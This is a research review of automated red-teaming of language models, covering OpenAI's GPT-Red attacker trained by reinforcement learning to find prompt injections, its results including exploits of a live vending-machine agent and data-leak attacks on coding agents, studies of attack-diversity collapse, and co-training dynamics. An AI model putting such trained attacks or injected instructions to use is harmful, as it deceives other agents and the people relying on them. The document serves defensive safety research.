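The attacker, GPT-Red, started from GPT-5.5 and trained against many targets. As Wallace and colleagues describe it, each training step begins with the choice of a target, a task, a place to insert the attack and a malicious goal. The attacker tries attacks on the target, revises them and submits one. An attack that breaks the rules earns nothing. Otherwise, the training program inserts it into the task and lets the target continue. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the target earns one for resisting and finishing the original task. The program then updates both models.

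The researchers built the scenarios by converting tasks they already used to train their models' abilities. The tasks include web browsing, email and calendars, calls to software functions, programming, and images such as screenshots and scanned receipts. Reusing tasks makes it easy to add scenarios as OpenAI trains its models on new kinds of work.

In preliminary experiments with only one target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The researchers therefore trained an early version against nine frozen targets, then tried the attacks that worked on each target against the other eight. Many did not transfer, so the attacker had learned to look for each target's particular weaknesses. The attacker was thus amortizing over targets as well as scenarios, and its trial queries let it tell the targets apart.

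In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues compared ways of training a target. A target trained alongside a learning attacker improved faster and ended up more robust than targets trained against language models that were only instructed to attack. They also report, without showing the data, that attackers trained against a fixed target did well mainly on that target and were more likely to repeat themselves.

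The paper's main text omits several details of the main run, including the number of targets, how many of them changed during training, the number of scenarios and the exact amount of computation. OpenAI has not released GPT-Red, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

### How strong GPT-Red is

To test GPT-Red on new scenarios, the researchers recreated a 2025 prompt-injection competition whose goals and environments differed from those in training. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors.

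Part of this lead comes from being able to test attacks before submitting them. GPT-5.5, which had no attack training, did about as well as the humans when it wrote one attack without access to the target. It did much better when it could query the target, though still not as well as GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

Another test used ten scenarios in which the attacker tried to make a coding agent leak data. The attackers could choose which scenario to work on and apply lessons from one to the next. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Each attacker had three runs, and the ranking was clear even with so few scenarios.

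GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing in a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals on the real system: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for $0.50, and canceling another customer's order. This is a single case, but it shows that attacks developed in simulation can work on a live system.

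### What the 0.05% figure means

After training GPT-5.6 on attacks from the finished GPT-Red, OpenAI found that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged over single attempts in held-out environments. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts at one scenario would still have about a 39% chance of breaking it.

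The figure is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the weaknesses GPT-Red had learned to exploit, and that the fix extends to environments outside the training set. GPT-Red could still adjust its attacks by querying the new model, but its parameters were fitted to earlier targets, and the new model had trained on its output. The 0.05% therefore does not show how GPT-5.6 Sol would do against a retrained GPT-Red or an attacker built differently.

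GPT-5.6 did less well in the paper's other tests. In the recreated competition, where the attacks are indirect injections, GPT-Red's success rate against it was below 4%. The researchers also trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. For other tests, they left some datasets and all agentic coding out of training. Between 11% and just under 50% of attacks succeeded across these held-out tests. Some of the tests used attacks chosen for their strength, and scoring errors may account for some failures, but the success rates are still far above 0.05%.

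GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the original competition, after the researchers corrected one scoring error. Those attacks were written for older models, so this is a regression test. OpenAI reports that the model kept its general abilities and did not start refusing legitimate requests, which would have been the simplest way to lower the attack success rate.

### Whether a changing target keeps attacks varied

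Suppose attack A succeeds 90% of the time and attack B 60%. An attacker trained only on success will favor A. If an update to the target then cuts A's success rate to 20%, the attacker should switch to B. Co-training should therefore counteract mode collapse.

Liu and colleagues found this effect when they compared their self-play attacker with one trained against a fixed target. They had a language model sort the attacks into 35 tactics. The attacker trained against a fixed target used the same tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the self-play attacks. The self-play attacks were as varied as an even mix of 4.6 tactics, compared with 1.9 for the other attacker.

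Two studies from November 2026 point the other way. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, co-trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker and a smaller target, Phi-4-mini, in three separate runs. Each run had 12 rounds, with two updates to the attacker and then one to the target in each round. The attacker's only reward was success. After every attacker update, it wrote eight attacks for each of 26 behaviors kept out of training. Tava measured how much of the original variety remained:

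ADR = Σ_b d_b(now) / Σ_b d_b(before training),

where d_b is the average embedding distance between attacks written for the same behavior b. ADR stands for attack diversity retention. It equals 1 if the attacks are as varied as they were before training.

By the end, ADR had fallen by 37% to 39%, to between 0.61 and 0.63. The share of behaviors where the first attack succeeded had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Variety did not fall immediately, and in two runs it first rose well above its original level. ADR first dropped below 0.75 after 10 to 12 attacker updates, and it took 20 to 22 updates to be clearly below that level for three measurements in a row.

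Some of the decline occurred because attacks got longer, and longer attacks tend to have embeddings that are closer together. Comparing attacks of similar length raised the final values to about 0.7. Pooled over the runs, requests framed as fiction or hypothetical questions grew from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% at the end, although one run kept a fairly even mix of strategies.

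All three runs updated the target, so they could not show what effect the updates had. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, also by Tava, therefore compared three new runs from the same starting point. One updated the target as before, one kept it frozen, and one updated it but halved the attacker's learning rate.

| | Target updated | Target frozen | Target updated, slower attacker |
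|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 attacker updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 attacker updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First update with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Successful attacks after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

Updating the target delayed the narrowing by about six attacker updates but did not prevent it. The two runs with the normal learning rate ended at nearly the same level. The slower attacker kept more variety, partly because it had learned less by then.

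The length of the delay is uncertain because each condition had only one run. In the first study, ADR fell below 0.75 after 12, 10 and 11 updates in three runs with an updated target, hardly later than the 10 updates it took with a frozen target. But at the twelfth update, ADR was still 0.70 to 0.76 in those three runs, well above the 0.496 with a frozen target. Updating the target seems to slow the narrowing, though perhaps by fewer than six updates.

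One likely reason for the disagreement with Liu and colleagues is that Tava's target learned very little. Each update used at most 64 successful attacks and about 12 optimization steps. Late in training, 57% to 65% of the attacks still worked on the updated target, so training put little pressure on the attacker to abandon them. In the self-play study, by contrast, the target became steadily harder to attack. Records from Tava's second study fit this explanation. New attacks that resembled earlier successes succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than others, and this advantage was about as large just after a target update as at other times.

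The variety measures differ as well. Tava compared attacks written for the same behavior, while the self-play study compared attacks from many seed prompts. In the self-play study, the attacker trained against a fixed target drifted away from those prompts and kept returning to a few subjects, which would lower its measured variety even if its methods stayed the same.

A target that grows stronger may not be enough to keep attacks varied. In the self-play study, the least varied attacks came from a version with the same co-training but no private reasoning. *Learning to Attack and Defend* also reports a collapse in variety, even though its target became much more robust. In the GPT-Red experiment, by contrast, the attacker learned different attacks for its nine targets even though they were frozen. Training against targets with different weaknesses therefore seems to produce more varied attacks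 than training against one target that changes, although nobody has compared the two directly under equal conditions.

### Cycling and forgetting

During co-training, the attacker's success rate often falls when the target learns to resist a strategy and recovers when the attacker finds another. This cycle can continue without either model improving. Suppose there are only two attacks, A and B, and the target can guard against only one at a time. The attacker uses A until the target guards against it, then switches to B. When the target guards against B, it loses its resistance to A, and the attacker returns to A.

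Let p be the probability that the attacker uses A, and q the probability that the target guards against A. The attack succeeds when the target is guarding against the other one, so the success rate is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

If each side keeps adjusting in the direction that improves its own result, then

dp/dt = 1 − 2q and dq/dt = 2p − 1.

Under these equations, (p − ½)² + (q − ½)² never changes, so the two models circle the equilibrium at p = q = ½ without getting closer to it. A tester who looked only at the latest attacker and target would see them keep changing and might mistake this for progress.

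Averaged over a full circle, however, p and q are both ½, which is why stored opponents can help. A target that trains against a mixture of all past attackers faces A and B equally often, so it gains nothing by defending less against one to defend more against the other. Likewise, an attacker that trains against past targets is still rewarded for attacks that fail against the latest target but work on others.

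Real targets can often learn to resist both attacks, which ends the cycle. To check for cycling, a tester can save copies of both models during training and run every attacker against every target. Wallace and colleagues did this in their smaller experiment and found that later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the target, so the attacker was not simply forgetting old skills as it learned new ones. The test covered one kind of task, and a longer run on more varied tasks might give different results.

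Co-training methods differ in how much they reuse from earlier training. MART's attacker learns from the two most recent sets of successful attacks, and its target learns from the latest prompts, so either could lose earlier skills. *Active Attacks* deliberately erases what the attacker has learned but keeps its attacks, then trains the final target on all of them together so that the most recent ones do not dominate. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) combines self-play, in which one model plays both attacker and target, with experience replay, which means training again on stored examples. GPT-Red trained against a set of earlier OpenAI models.

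A stored attacker can write new attacks, and a stored target lets the current attacker practice on old weaknesses. But storing whole models takes more memory than storing attacks, and spreading training over many opponents leaves less practice against each.

### The danger of a strong attacker

An attacker that works on many scenarios and targets would be as useful to a criminal as to a tester. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a 14-billion-parameter attacker trained only against GPT-4.1 succeeded on 82% to 93% of harmful requests when tested on three other companies' models. Someone who obtained such an attacker would not have to pay to train it or know how to build one. A developer can repair the weakness behind a leaked attack, but a leaked attacker can keep producing new attacks, and whoever has it can train it further.

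Attack training also adds attacking ability that is hard to get by only removing a model's refusals. Against GPT-4.1, models whose safety training had been undone succeeded on 11% to 53% of AdvBench requests, while the best trained attackers in the same study succeeded on 90% or more. Keeping a trained attacker private therefore does withhold a capability, at least among models of this size.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains separate attacker and target models against each other and describes the attacker as a reusable testing tool. It recommends keeping the attacker, its prompts and its training records in controlled settings, for authorized testing only. Tava likewise kept the attacks and the trained parts of the models private and published only numerical summaries.

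OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally and keeps it separate from the models it deploys. GPT-5.6 learns to resist GPT-Red's attacks without learning to write them. Self-play with a single model makes this separation difficult, because the released target has the same parameters as the attacker, and a user might be able to get it to write attacks with the right instructions.

Because OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally, other developers cannot test their models with it, and independent researchers cannot check its results or find out which weaknesses it misses. OpenAI could reduce these limits without releasing the model, for instance by letting outside evaluators submit targets and receive only the success rates. Secrecy also depends on keeping the attacker's parameters secure, and it does not stop others from training their own attackers with the methods OpenAI has published.
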